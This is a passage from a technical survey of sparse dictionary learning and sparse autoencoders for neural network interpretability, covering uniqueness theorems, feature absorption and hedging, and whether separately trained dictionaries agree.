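so all $k$-sparse codes are unique exactly when $\operatorname{spark}(A) > 2k$. (David Donoho and Michael Elad coined the name in 2003.) The three directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ have spark 3, which is why only codes with one active feature were unique there.

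The spark is at most $d+1$, and a random Gaussian matrix reaches this maximum with probability one. At a width of 4,096, that would allow up to 2,048 active features. A structured dictionary can have a much smaller spark. *Sparse Signal Processing with Frame Theory* (2012) gives the example of a dictionary of $d$ single spikes and $d$ waves. The signal of evenly spaced spikes from the first section is its own Fourier transform, so $\sqrt d$ spikes and $\sqrt d$ waves can cancel exactly. For $d = 4{,}096$, the spark is therefore at most 128.

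Even a high spark guarantees little if the activations contain noise, because independent columns can be very nearly dependent. It is also NP-hard to check whether the spark exceeds $2k$. Coherence gives a bound that is easy to compute. Suppose $s$ columns of length 1 are dependent, and take the dot product of their combination with the column that has the largest coefficient. The other $s-1$ terms have to cancel that column's own contribution, which requires $(s-1)\mu \ge 1$. Hence

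$$\operatorname{spark}(A) \ \ge\ 1 + \frac{1}{\mu} .$$

Anyone can compute this bound for a trained SAE, but it is often useless. A single pair of latents with a cosine similarity of 0.9 lowers it to 2.1, which guarantees unique codes only for $k = 1$.

### One dictionary for the whole collection

In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) showed that the same condition on $A$ also settles the second question if the data are varied enough. Suppose that $\operatorname{spark}(A) > 2k$, that there is no noise, and that every combination of $k$ features occurs often enough with varied values. Then any dictionary with $m$ columns that reproduces every activation vector with a $k$-sparse code must be $A$, up to the order and scale of its columns. The dictionary doesn't have to satisfy any other condition, so it doesn't matter which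 algorithm found it.

For $k = 1$ the proof is short. Suppose we have $m$ activation vectors, each with a different feature active. If another dictionary with $m$ columns represents each vector using one column, it must have a column parallel to each $a_i$. Two features can't share a column, because their directions would then be parallel and the spark would be 2. The $m$ columns therefore match the $m$ features one to one.

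With $k = 2$, the activation vectors that combine features 1 and 2 lie in a plane. The rival has only finitely many pairs of columns, so if there are enough vectors, at least two that aren't parallel must be combinations of the same pair, and that pair spans the same plane. The same argument applies to features 1 and 3. The two planes meet in the line along $a_1$, and a combinatorial argument shows that the rival must have a column on that line. The proof for larger $k$ is similar.

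The theorem requires an impractical amount of data. If the feature values are random, it requires $k+1$ vectors from each of the $\binom{m}{k}$ combinations, which is about 190 trillion vectors for 100 features with 10 active. Far fewer can be enough, since Barin-Pacela and colleagues recovered a dictionary of that size almost perfectly from 1,000. For a million features with 100 active, the theorem requires about $10^{444}$ vectors, more than any collection of text could provide.

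Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) proved in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that far fewer combinations are enough. The main requirement is that the observed combinations containing any given feature have no other feature in common. For example, suppose nine features are arranged in a $3 \times 3$ grid, and the only observed combinations are the three rows and the three columns. Each feature's row and column share only that feature, so these six combinations are enough, out of the 84 possible combinations of three features. The columns of $A$ also need to be independent only within the union of any two observed combinations. However, the proof still requires a very large number of vectors for each combination.

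Their theorem allows for noise, and the error in the directions grows at most in proportion to it. The theorem also covers dictionaries that are too large, but its guarantee weakens with each extra column. In the grid example, each extra column can remove one feature from the guarantee, so no features are guaranteed when the dictionary has twice the true number of columns. Researchers who choose a large dictionary to be safe therefore can't rely on this theorem.

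In a real network, one can list which learned latents occur together and test whether each can be distinguished from the rest. But the theorem's assumption is about the true features, which might occur in combinations that the latents don't reveal.

### Features that always occur together

Suppose features 1 and 2 have the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and feature 2 always has twice the value of feature 1. Whenever they are active, they add

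$$t\,(1, 0) + 2t\,(0, 1) = (t, 2t)$$

to the activation vector. A dictionary with the single column $(1, 2)/\sqrt5$ reconstructs this perfectly. So does one with the columns $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$, each with the coefficient $t$. There are infinitely many such pairs, and the activation vectors are the same under all of them. No method that only reconstructs activations can identify the original two directions, however much data of this kind it has.

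A sparsity penalty favours the single merged column over the true original pair. The pair gives an L1 norm of $3t$ with two active latents, while the merged column gives $\sqrt5\,t \approx 2.24t$ with one.

If the proportion varies, the activation vectors spread over part of a plane. A single column cannot reconstruct them all exactly, but many pairs of columns in that plane can.

To separate the two features, a researcher needs an input that contains one without the other, or information from outside the activations. If every French passage in the data is about tax law, adding French recipes may be enough. This works when the researcher already suspects which two properties have merged. A researcher who hasn't thought of one of the features can't tell from the merged latent that it combines two.

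### Guarantees for the usual objective

The uniqueness theorems describe exact solutions but give no method for finding one. In *Sparse and spurious*, Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014) studied the objective that people minimise in practice, squared error plus an L1 penalty with weight $\lambda$. They proved that, with high probability, it has a local minimum close to the true dictionary. This holds with some noise and even some outliers unrelated to the dictionary. With no noise or outliers, the minimum approaches the true dictionary as $\lambda$ goes to zero.

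One of their conditions limits how much any direction overlaps with $k$ others in total:

$$\max_i \ \max_{|S| \le k,\ i \notin S}\ \sum_{j \in S} |a_i \cdot a_j| \ \le\ \frac14 .$$

For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the smallest possible coherence is about 0.016, which would allow up to 16 active features. Another condition, which also depends on the number of features per dimension, fails at this size even for one active feature ($k = 1$). Gribonval and colleagues think their limit on the number of features comes from the method of proof. The required number of activation vectors grows in proportion to $d m^3$.

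The other assumptions concern the codes. Every combination of $k$ features has to be equally likely, which is false for text. The signs of the active coefficients also have to be uncorrelated, so that two active features agree in sign as often as they disagree. The usual SAE model violates this assumption by design, because its codes are non-negative and all active coefficients are therefore positive.

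Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the loss has a local minimum near the true dictionary, and training from a random start may reach a different one. By 2014, other researchers had proved that certain fast algorithms find the true dictionary, but nobody had yet tested those algorithms on practical problems.

### The best possible SAE in a simple case

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, derived a formula for an optimal SAE under strong simplifications. Their SAE has no biases and no sparsity penalty, and each latent's probe equals its dictionary column. The features are independent and non-negative, and directions that overlap form opposite pairs or polygons, with no positive dot products. According to their theorem, the true dictionary is then an optimal solution, with unused latents if $M > m$, and the code is

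$$\hat z = \mathrm{ReLU}(A^\top A z) .$$

The code can be wrong even when the directions are right. Suppose the directions are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, with the values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The activation vector is then $(0.5, 0.2)$, and the SAE returns the code $(0.5, 0.2, 0)$. Feature 2, which was the strongest of the three, now has less than half the value of feature 1, and feature 3 has a value of zero. Basis pursuit would return the same code, because this code reconstructs the activation vector perfectly with less total activity than the true one. The contributions of features 2 and 3 partly cancelled in the activation vector, so the information about their separate values was lost before the SAE was applied.

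If the features are extremely rare, two are almost never active at once, so there is nothing to cancel. Cui and colleagues state that in this limit the SAE recovers the features exactly and that, if $M = m$, the true dictionary is the only optimal one.

The claim of uniqueness does not always hold, though. Four ReLU latents that point both ways along two perpendicular axes can reconstruct every point in the plane, because $x = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The same is true if the axes are rotated by 45 degrees. When the true features have four such directions, the true dictionary and the rotated one therefore both achieve zero loss, however rare the features are. A TopK limit of one active latent would rule out the rotated dictionary.

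Their assumption about dot products is the easiest to assess. As before, it fails for any layer with more than $2d$ features, including the one in their own synthetic test, which had 200 features in 20 dimensions. The general trend still held in that test, with each latent responding to fewer features as the features became rarer.

For features that are not so rare, they propose a reweighted loss,

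$$\|\Gamma (y - \hat y)\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\Gamma$ is a diagonal matrix with one weight for each coordinate of the activation vector. The idea is to give less weight to coordinates that mix many features, since overlaps there let the SAE reconstruct $y$ well with the wrong $z$. Nobody knows which coordinates these are, so the method uses a coordinate's variance as a proxy, with high variance counting as a sign of little mixing.

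In the synthetic test, the new loss reduced the error in estimating the true feature values when the features were less sparse. On Pythia-160M, it raised the latents' interpretability scores by an average of 3.8 percentage points across the 12 layers. This gain is useful, but it doesn't show that the latents are closer to the true features, because a merged latent can also be easy to describe.

### A training method with a guarantee

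In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) start from assumptions closer to how people use SAEs. They use the sparse model from the first section with non-negative feature values. They exclude negative values because the opposite of a concept's direction would often stand for something else.

Their method, bias adaptation, controls how often each latent is active by adjusting the latent's bias during training, instead of using an L1 penalty or TopK. This is meant to keep activity sparse without letting latents die. They prove that the method recovers all the true features if the data follow their model and meet further conditions. This is a stronger kind of result than that of Gribonval and colleagues, because it describes where training ends up as well as where a minimum lies.

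The proof covers a simpler algorithm than the one used on language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. In those experiments, the practical version matched the best trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity, and learned more consistent features than the methods it was compared with. The guarantee applies only if the activations came from a sparse, non-negative mixture. Researchers can't check this directly on a real network, though they can measure how often each latent is active, which is the quantity the method controls.

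### Why the classical theorems don't apply to SAEs

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines identifiability without reference to the true dictionary. It calls an SAE nearly identifiable if two training runs with unlimited data would give nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign. Researchers can test this without knowing the true features, but it is a weaker property than recovering the true dictionary, since both runs can learn the same latent that merges different true features.

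They name three properties of SAEs that keep the classical theorems from applying. First, SAEs don't allow negative codes, which leads them to learn pairs of nearly opposite columns. The absolute cosine between such columns is close to 1, and an exactly opposite pair gives the dictionary a spark of 2. Second, the learned columns aren't guaranteed to overlap little enough for the codes to be unique. Third, the one-pass encoder can't compute the optimal codes that the theorems describe.

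They also prove that for some dictionaries, given any continuous sparse encoder, there is another encoder that reconstructs the data to the same accuracy but activates different latents on some inputs, so agreeing on the dictionary doesn't guarantee agreeing on which latents are active.

Their positive result replaces the restricted isometry property with a version that one can estimate. It has to hold only for the union of two sets of latents that are active on actual inputs, much as in the theorem of Garfinkle and Hillar. For such a set $S$, they measure

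$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{\substack{i, j \in S \\ i \neq j}} (\hat a_i \cdot \hat a_j)^2 ,$$

which is zero if the columns are perpendicular. If two SAEs satisfy this version of the property, reconstruct the data well and have sufficiently varied combinations of latents, their dictionaries and codes must nearly agree. The condition on variety again rules out two latents that always occur together.

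The remedy has three parts, one for each property. A version of TopK keeps the $K$ readings largest in absolute value, a penalty on $R(S)$ discourages overlaps, and a five-step encoder similar to LISTA replaces the single-pass encoder. Nelson and colleagues added these one at a time and compared separate training runs on synthetic data with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. The table shows the average cosine between matched directions and the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

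| SAE | Synthetic, cosine | Synthetic, shared latents | Pythia-160M, cosine | Pythia-160M, shared latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| + either sign | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| + overlap penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| + five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On synthetic data, the full remedy worked almost perfectly, but the comparison puts ordinary TopK at a disadvantage because the true codes had both positive and negative values and TopK can use only positive ones. On Pythia-160M, allowing both signs helped, but the five-step encoder undid the gain, even though it had the lowest reconstruction error. Results were similar on DINOv2, an image network. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem lies in the optimisation.

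The penalty had a clearer effect when orthogonal matching pursuit replaced the SAE's encoder. On Pythia-160M, the share of latents in common was then 0.398 without the penalty and 0.472 with it. The dictionaries themselves agreed slightly less with the penalty, so it seems to make the codes more nearly unique, but not the directions.

The theorem's conditions all concern learned quantities, which researchers can at least estimate. Adding the penalty reduced $R(S)$ on Pythia-160M from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the 0.10 expected from random directions. The results meet the reconstruction condition less well, because the error was 15 to 18 per cent of the activations' squared length and the theorem guarantees agreement only as the error approaches zero.

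In their interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that high coherence is probably unavoidable in language models because the concepts themselves are correlated. They describe work that instead changes the network by fine-tuning it together with an SAE whose columns must be nearly perpendicular. This can make the features identifiable, but they are then features of the altered network.

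### What an optimal dictionary must look like

The results so far assume something about how the features produce the data, and then ask whether a method recovers them. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, takes any data at all and asks what a dictionary must look like if it minimises the L1 objective with non-negative codes. For two latents $i$ and $j$, let $\bar z_j$ be the average value of latent $j$, and let

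$$u_j = \frac{\hat z_j}{\bar z_j} - 1 ,$$

which is $-1$ when latent $j$ is off. At an optimum, $-\hat a_i \cdot \hat a_j$ must lie between the lowest and highest values that $u_j$ takes while latent $i$ is off.

Rare, independent features pass this test easily. While one feature is off, the other is sometimes off too, which gives $-1$, and sometimes active at more than twice its average, which gives more than 1. Every possible cosine lies between these two values.

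An optimal dictionary can't have separate directions for a general feature and a more specific one, even if the network does. Suppose one latent stands for dogs and another for labradors. Whenever the dog latent is off, the labrador latent is off too, so $u_j$ is always $-1$. The cosine then has to be 1, which means the two latents have the same direction.

The cause is the same as for features that always occur together. If the dog and labrador directions are perpendicular and both features have the value 1, using both latents adds 2 to the L1 penalty. Using a single labrador latent that points halfway between them adds $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. Training can therefore produce a dictionary that has a latent for each breed but no general dog latent, which researchers call feature splitting, or one that has a dog latent that stays off for labradors, which they call feature absorption.

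Dorrell also explains the pairs of opposite columns. In a one-dimensional example with a very small penalty, a quantity gets one latent if it is active less than half the time and two latents pointing in opposite directions if it is active more often.

Making the dictionary larger doesn't solve the problem. With enough latents, one optimum gives each activation vector its own latent, because a single latent pointing at the vector incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two that add up to it. So the splitting that Bricken and colleagues saw in larger dictionaries doesn't necessarily mean that these dictionaries were closer to the network's own features.

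This condition is easier to check on a real network than the others, because checking it requires only the codes and the cosines. In an SAE for GPT-2 Small, Dorrell found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on the text collection used for training, and none on English Wikipedia, but did find violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. In the French text, for example, a latent for French loan words was active whenever a latent for words like "as" was. The pair met the condition on English text because the "as" latent was sometimes active without the loan-word latent. Whether two directions can both belong to an optimal dictionary therefore depends on the text as well as on the network.

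## Whether separately trained dictionaries agree

SAE training starts from random weights, and its loss has many local minima. If the features are real and training finds them, two runs with different starting weights should end up with the same directions. A direction that appears in only one run is a poor candidate for something the network uses, though agreement between runs wouldn't prove that the directions are right.

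### Matching two dictionaries

The columns of a dictionary have no natural order, so latent 7 in one run may correspond to latent 20,000 in another. To compare two dictionaries with unit-length columns $\hat a_i$ and $\hat a'_j$, researchers compute the cosine of every pair and look for the one-to-one assignment $\pi$ with the largest total:

$$\max_{\pi} \ \sum_{i=1}^{M} \hat a_i \cdot \hat a'_{\pi(i)} .$$

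The Hungarian algorithm efficiently finds the best one-to-one matching between the columns of two dictionaries. A faster method matches each column to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if several columns share the same neighbour. In practice the two methods give nearly the same results.

This procedure pairs every column with another, however poor the match, so the comparison also needs a threshold. Most studies use a cosine of 0.7, which is far above the value of about 0.15 expected for the best match to a direction among 32,768 random ones in 768 dimensions. But two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are still 46 degrees apart, and each accounts for only 49 per cent of the other's squared length.

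The criterion for a match can completely change whether two dictionaries appear to agree. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5 to 50 million activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They matched the encoder probes and the dictionary directions separately, then counted how often both matchings chose the same partner and how many of those pairs also had both cosine similarities above 0.7.

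| SAE | Activation vectors | Same partner in both matchings | Both cosines also above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |

So the same two dictionaries can share 67 per cent of their latents or 2 per cent, depending on the criterion. The looser criterion is too loose, because it matches a latent for medical terms with a latent for mathematical expressions and code. Even the strict figures may overstate the agreement. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latents have the same index number in both dictionaries, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same random weights.

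### Runs that differ only in the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents. For SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, the figure was 30 per cent.

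Across nine runs on Pythia-160M with different seeds, about 35 per cent of a run's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly with more seeds, and the best-fitting curve levels off above zero. Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, yet the latent paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. An interpretable latent can therefore be missing from another run, although latents shared by more runs had better descriptions on average.

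Longer training increased the overlap, while more latents or a larger $K$ reduced it. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did. Earlier studies had found more than 90 per cent agreement on GPT-2, but they used L1 penalties and smaller dictionaries.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. For every latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a direction whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of those runs, but 52 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of them and 10 per cent in at most 5 per cent. This test is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder, and the dictionaries are half the size of theirs.

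The design of the SAE also mattered:

| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |

The L1 penalty gives the most reproducible dictionary and the worst reconstruction. More training reduced the unstable share of the TopK dictionary at first, but that share levelled off at about 8 per cent, even with 10 billion tokens.

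The unstable latents matter less than the stable ones. Switching off a set of stable latents damaged GPT-2's predictions more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents are also active on fewer tokens, 0.18 per cent on average compared with 0.44 per cent for stable latents, and more of them respond to fragments of words.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the unstable latents come from features whose directions are crowded into a small subspace. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the uniqueness conditions of the last section fail there, and each run can pick different columns that span the same plane. They built an artificial example with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane. The 80 features outside the plane reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs.

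The evidence that this happens in GPT-2 is weaker. The unstable directions of one run lie mostly in the subspace spanned by those of another. But the effective dimension of that subspace is about 60 per cent of the layer's width, so even a random direction would have around 60 per cent of its squared length in it. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

One remedy for disagreement between runs is to pool their latents, keep the ones that reappear most often, and train briefly starting from those. The resulting SAE was more reproducible than an ordinary one and explained almost as much variance.

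### Larger dictionaries

Dictionaries of different sizes can't match one to one, but a larger one might contain everything in a smaller one plus finer detail. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), using eight SAEs for GPT-2 with 768 to 98,304 latents. They were looking for a canonical set of units, meaning a unique and complete set whose units can't be broken down further.

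Leask and colleagues' first method, SAE stitching, inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE tended to reduce the error, so they used 0.7 as the threshold. (On Gemma-2-2B they had to use 0.4, another sign that no threshold suits every case.) The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 below 0.7, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. One of the 657 was for the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to it.

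Some of the remaining latents resembled several latents of the smaller SAE. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, needs two active latents to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one. Sparsity therefore favours the nine combinations, although they contain no information that the six latents lack.

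To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions in the first SAE's dictionary. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time. However, the parts explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. GPT-2 may still use Einstein as a unit and give him a direction close to those of related concepts.

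Larger SAEs therefore learn some features that smaller SAEs missed, along with finer versions and combinations of features that the smaller ones had already found. A researcher who sees only the larger dictionary can't easily tell which kind a given feature is.

### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Feature splitting, in which narrower latents replace a general one, can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one latent for tokens starting with a capital L and another for tokens starting with a lowercase l. Anyone who wants the general feature can combine the two.

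Absorption is harder to notice. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, one latent seemed to detect words that start with S, but it stayed off for the word "short", and a latent for "short" was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction for initial S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much to the S direction. When Chanin and colleagues switched it off, the model became much less inclined to name S as the first letter. After they removed the S component from the latent's direction, switching it off had no significant effect.

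As in the dog and labrador example of the last section, this happens because a child feature ("short") never occurs without its parent ("starts with S"). Let their directions $a_c$ and $a_p$ be perpendicular, with length 1, and let both features have the value 1 when active. The true dictionary has the columns $a_p$ and $a_c$, and the absorbing one has $a_p$ and $(a_p + a_c)/\sqrt2$. Suppose the parent occurs on 25 per cent of inputs, and the child occurs on a fifth of those.

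| Input | Share of inputs | Active latents, honest | Active latents, absorbing | L1 norm, honest | L1 norm, absorbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 20% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Average over all inputs | | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, but the absorbing one has the smaller penalty. A one-pass encoder can easily produce the absorbing code. If the parent latent's probe is $a_p - a_c$, its output is 1 when the parent is alone and 0 when the child is also present.

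Training can also get there gradually. If the child's column points along $a_c + \delta a_p$, the L1 norm on inputs with both features is

$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2} ,$$

which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. (The proof in *A is for Absorption* lets the column grow longer instead, and the norm is then $2 - \delta$.)

In a toy experiment with four features, an SAE recovered all of them when they were independent. When one feature (the child) implied another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child. Even when the child occurred without the parent 5 per cent of the time, the parent's latent fell to 0.67 on inputs with both. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Absorption is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a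 latent as an alarm, because the latent may fail to fire on some inputs that contain its feature, and its most active examples don't reveal these exceptions.

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a different error, caused by the reconstruction loss. It occurs when a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features and the features are correlated. Suppose the same parent and child share a single latent, which has the value 1 whenever the parent is active. If its column is $a_p$, it misses the child on 5 per cent of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.05. If its column is $a_p + 0.2a_c$, the squared error is $0.2^2$ on inputs with the parent alone and $0.8^2$ on inputs with both, which averages 0.04 over all inputs. Even without a sparsity penalty, the latent therefore includes a little of the child's direction when the child is absent.

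In absorption, the child's column takes up the parent's direction, while in hedging the parent's column takes up the child's. Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but worsens absorption, so changing the number of latents alone can't be relied on to fix both.

### The case for stable features

These results suggest that SAE latents are partly arbitrary. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that most of the results are compatible with the existence of real features. They use the sparse model from the first section, with no noise and non-negative feature values. They also require $A$, and any alternative to it, to satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry property, so that no sparse code produces a vector close to zero.

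Suppose a second dictionary with $M$ columns also reproduces every activation vector exactly, using at most $K$ latents at a time. If every combination of $k$ features occurs with enough variety in its values, then by their first theorem $K$ must be at least $k$, whatever $M$ is. If $M = m$ and $K = k$, the second dictionary must be $A$ itself, much as in the theorem of Hillar and Sommer. If the second dictionary has even one column fewer than $A$, then $K$ must be at least $2k$.

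Peng and colleagues explain the doubling with an analogy to vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree next to a sidewalk could save a word by calling the pair a "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, they would then need a second word to cancel the sidewalk. The proof links each true direction to the columns of the rival dictionary that reconstruct it. If $K < 2k$, any group of true directions is linked to at least as many columns as there are directions in the group. Hall's marriage theorem then matches each true direction to a different column, so the number of columns $M$ can't be smaller than the number of true directions $m$.

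The theorem does not cover the nine colour-and-shape combinations, where one active latent replaces the two true features, because each feature there always has the same value when active. If blueness and squareness varied independently, the activation vectors for blue squares would spread over part of a plane, and no finite dictionary could reproduce them all using one latent at a time. How far the theorem applies to a real network therefore depends on how freely its feature values vary.

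The second theorem, which they call the recovery principle, concerns dictionaries that are too small. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, with the features in order from most to least common. If the dictionary has the right sparsity and its error is within a constant factor of the best possible, it recovers every feature with

$$p_i \ \ge\ C \sum_{j > M} p_j ,$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $M$ or $m$. The sum is the total frequency of the features that don't fit. A larger dictionary leaves out less, so it recovers the same common features and some rarer ones. The guarantee is weak. If $p_i$ falls as $1/i^2$, it covers a number of features of order $\sqrt M$, which is 64 for 4,096 latents if the constant is one. SAEs recovered a much larger share in the researchers' simulations.

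This theorem assumes that no feature implies another, and a third one covers families with a parent and two children. It guarantees latents that are active on the right inputs, though not the right directions, because for any $\lambda \ge 0$

$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\, a_p + z_c\, (a_c - \lambda a_p) ,$$

and both sides have the same latents active. Full absorption corresponds to $\lambda = -1$, which gives the parent's latent the value $z_p - z_c$. Peng and colleagues exclude it by assuming that the child's value sometimes exceeds the parent's, since the code would then be negative. In the toy experiment that produced full absorption, both values were always 1. So whether a large SAE should absorb features depends on something that nobody has measured in a language model, which is how strongly the child is active relative to its parent.

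### Tests on two embedding models

The theory predicts that features in small SAEs persist in larger ones, that SAEs trained on different texts share their common features, and that a large enough SAE has latents for parent and child features. Peng and colleagues tested this on Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into a single vector for search and comparison. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts, and raised $K$ from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew.

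In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6 per cent of the directions for Gemini and 69.4 per cent for Nemotron had a match in all five larger SAEs, at the usual threshold of 0.7. Matching latents by the correlation of their activity instead gave 59.7 and 66.4 per cent. More common features were more likely to persist.

To test the second prediction, they split the training data once at random and once by separating the datasets built from Wikipedia from the rest. SAEs trained on different data shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. Directions from principal component analysis, which depend heavily on the data, matched at most 15 per cent of the time, and typically about 1 per cent.

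The third test used labelled hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. On average, the two largest sizes were best at every level of each hierarchy. Latents for some parent categories disappeared as the SAE grew, then returned at a larger size. In the Gemini SAE with 512 latents, one latent detected between 88 and 100 per cent of the words in each of four groups, which start with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" detected all the "ah" words but only 24 to 39 per cent of the words in each of the other groups. Those groups had their own latents, which mixed the parent's direction with the child's. With 131,072 latents, a single latent again detected at least 93 per cent of every group.

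$K$ had grown along with the dictionary, so the larger dictionary may not be what ended the splitting. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same $K$ as the largest, the parent no longer disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents, which fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's evidence that most public SAEs are too sparse.

### How far this answers the earlier findings

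The 70 per cent reported by Peng and colleagues and the 30 per cent reported by Paulo and Belrose measure different things. Peng and colleagues searched larger dictionaries for matches to the latents of a small one, which gave each latent more possible matches, and compared only the dictionary columns. Paulo and Belrose compared two large dictionaries and required the encoders to agree too. At most 4,096 of the 131,072 latents in the largest SAE, about 3 per cent, can have a one-to-one match in the small dictionary. The test by Peng and colleagues is therefore evidence that dictionaries agree on the common features, but it does not assess most of the latents in a large dictionary.

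The recovery principle fits much of what the earlier studies found. It predicts that common features are stable and rare ones less so, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents are active more than twice as often as unstable ones. It would also explain why larger dictionaries agree less, since more of their latents represent rare features. It also predicts that new latents appear as a dictionary grows, as Leask and colleagues found. The combined latents they found may result from excessive sparsity, because their GPT-2 SAEs kept only about 35 to 44 latents active even as the dictionary grew more than a hundredfold.

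However, the main experiments don't include two runs that differ only in their seed, or any generative models. An embedding model gives each text a single vector and is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. A generative model has a vector for every token in every layer, and these vectors also carry information that later layers need to predict the next token, such as spelling and position. Nearly all the evidence of instability and absorption comes from generative models. Peng and colleagues suggest the internal activations of these models as a natural next test.

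Such a test would also have to deal with conflicting evidence about $K$. Allowing more active latents stopped the parents from disappearing in the embedding models, but it made separate runs agree less in the experiments on Pythia and GPT-2. Perhaps very sparse SAEs agree partly because they learn the same mixtures, in which case losing some of that agreement is not a drawback. Gerasimov and colleagues tested TopK only up to 80 active latents, well below the 200 or so that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend for Gemma-2-2B, so their results don't show whether agreement would recover at a higher $K$.

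## Finding the few units that carry a named concept

SAE training uses no labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each latent stands for. Researchers who already have a concept in mind can instead label passages by whether they contain it, then look for the units (neurons or SAE latents) that predict the label.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations. If $u$ lists the values of $p$ units on one input, a linear probe predicts that the concept is present when $w \cdot u + t$ is positive. A sparse probe may use at most $s$ of the units, so $\|w\|_0 \le s$. (Papers usually call this limit $k$, a letter already taken by the number of active features.) With one row of $U$ for each input and the labels in a column $c$, the task is roughly to solve

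$$c \approx Uw$$

for a sparse $w$. Unlike in dictionary learning, the matrix is known. But nobody chose it to make recovery easy, and many of its columns are strongly correlated.

### Choosing the units

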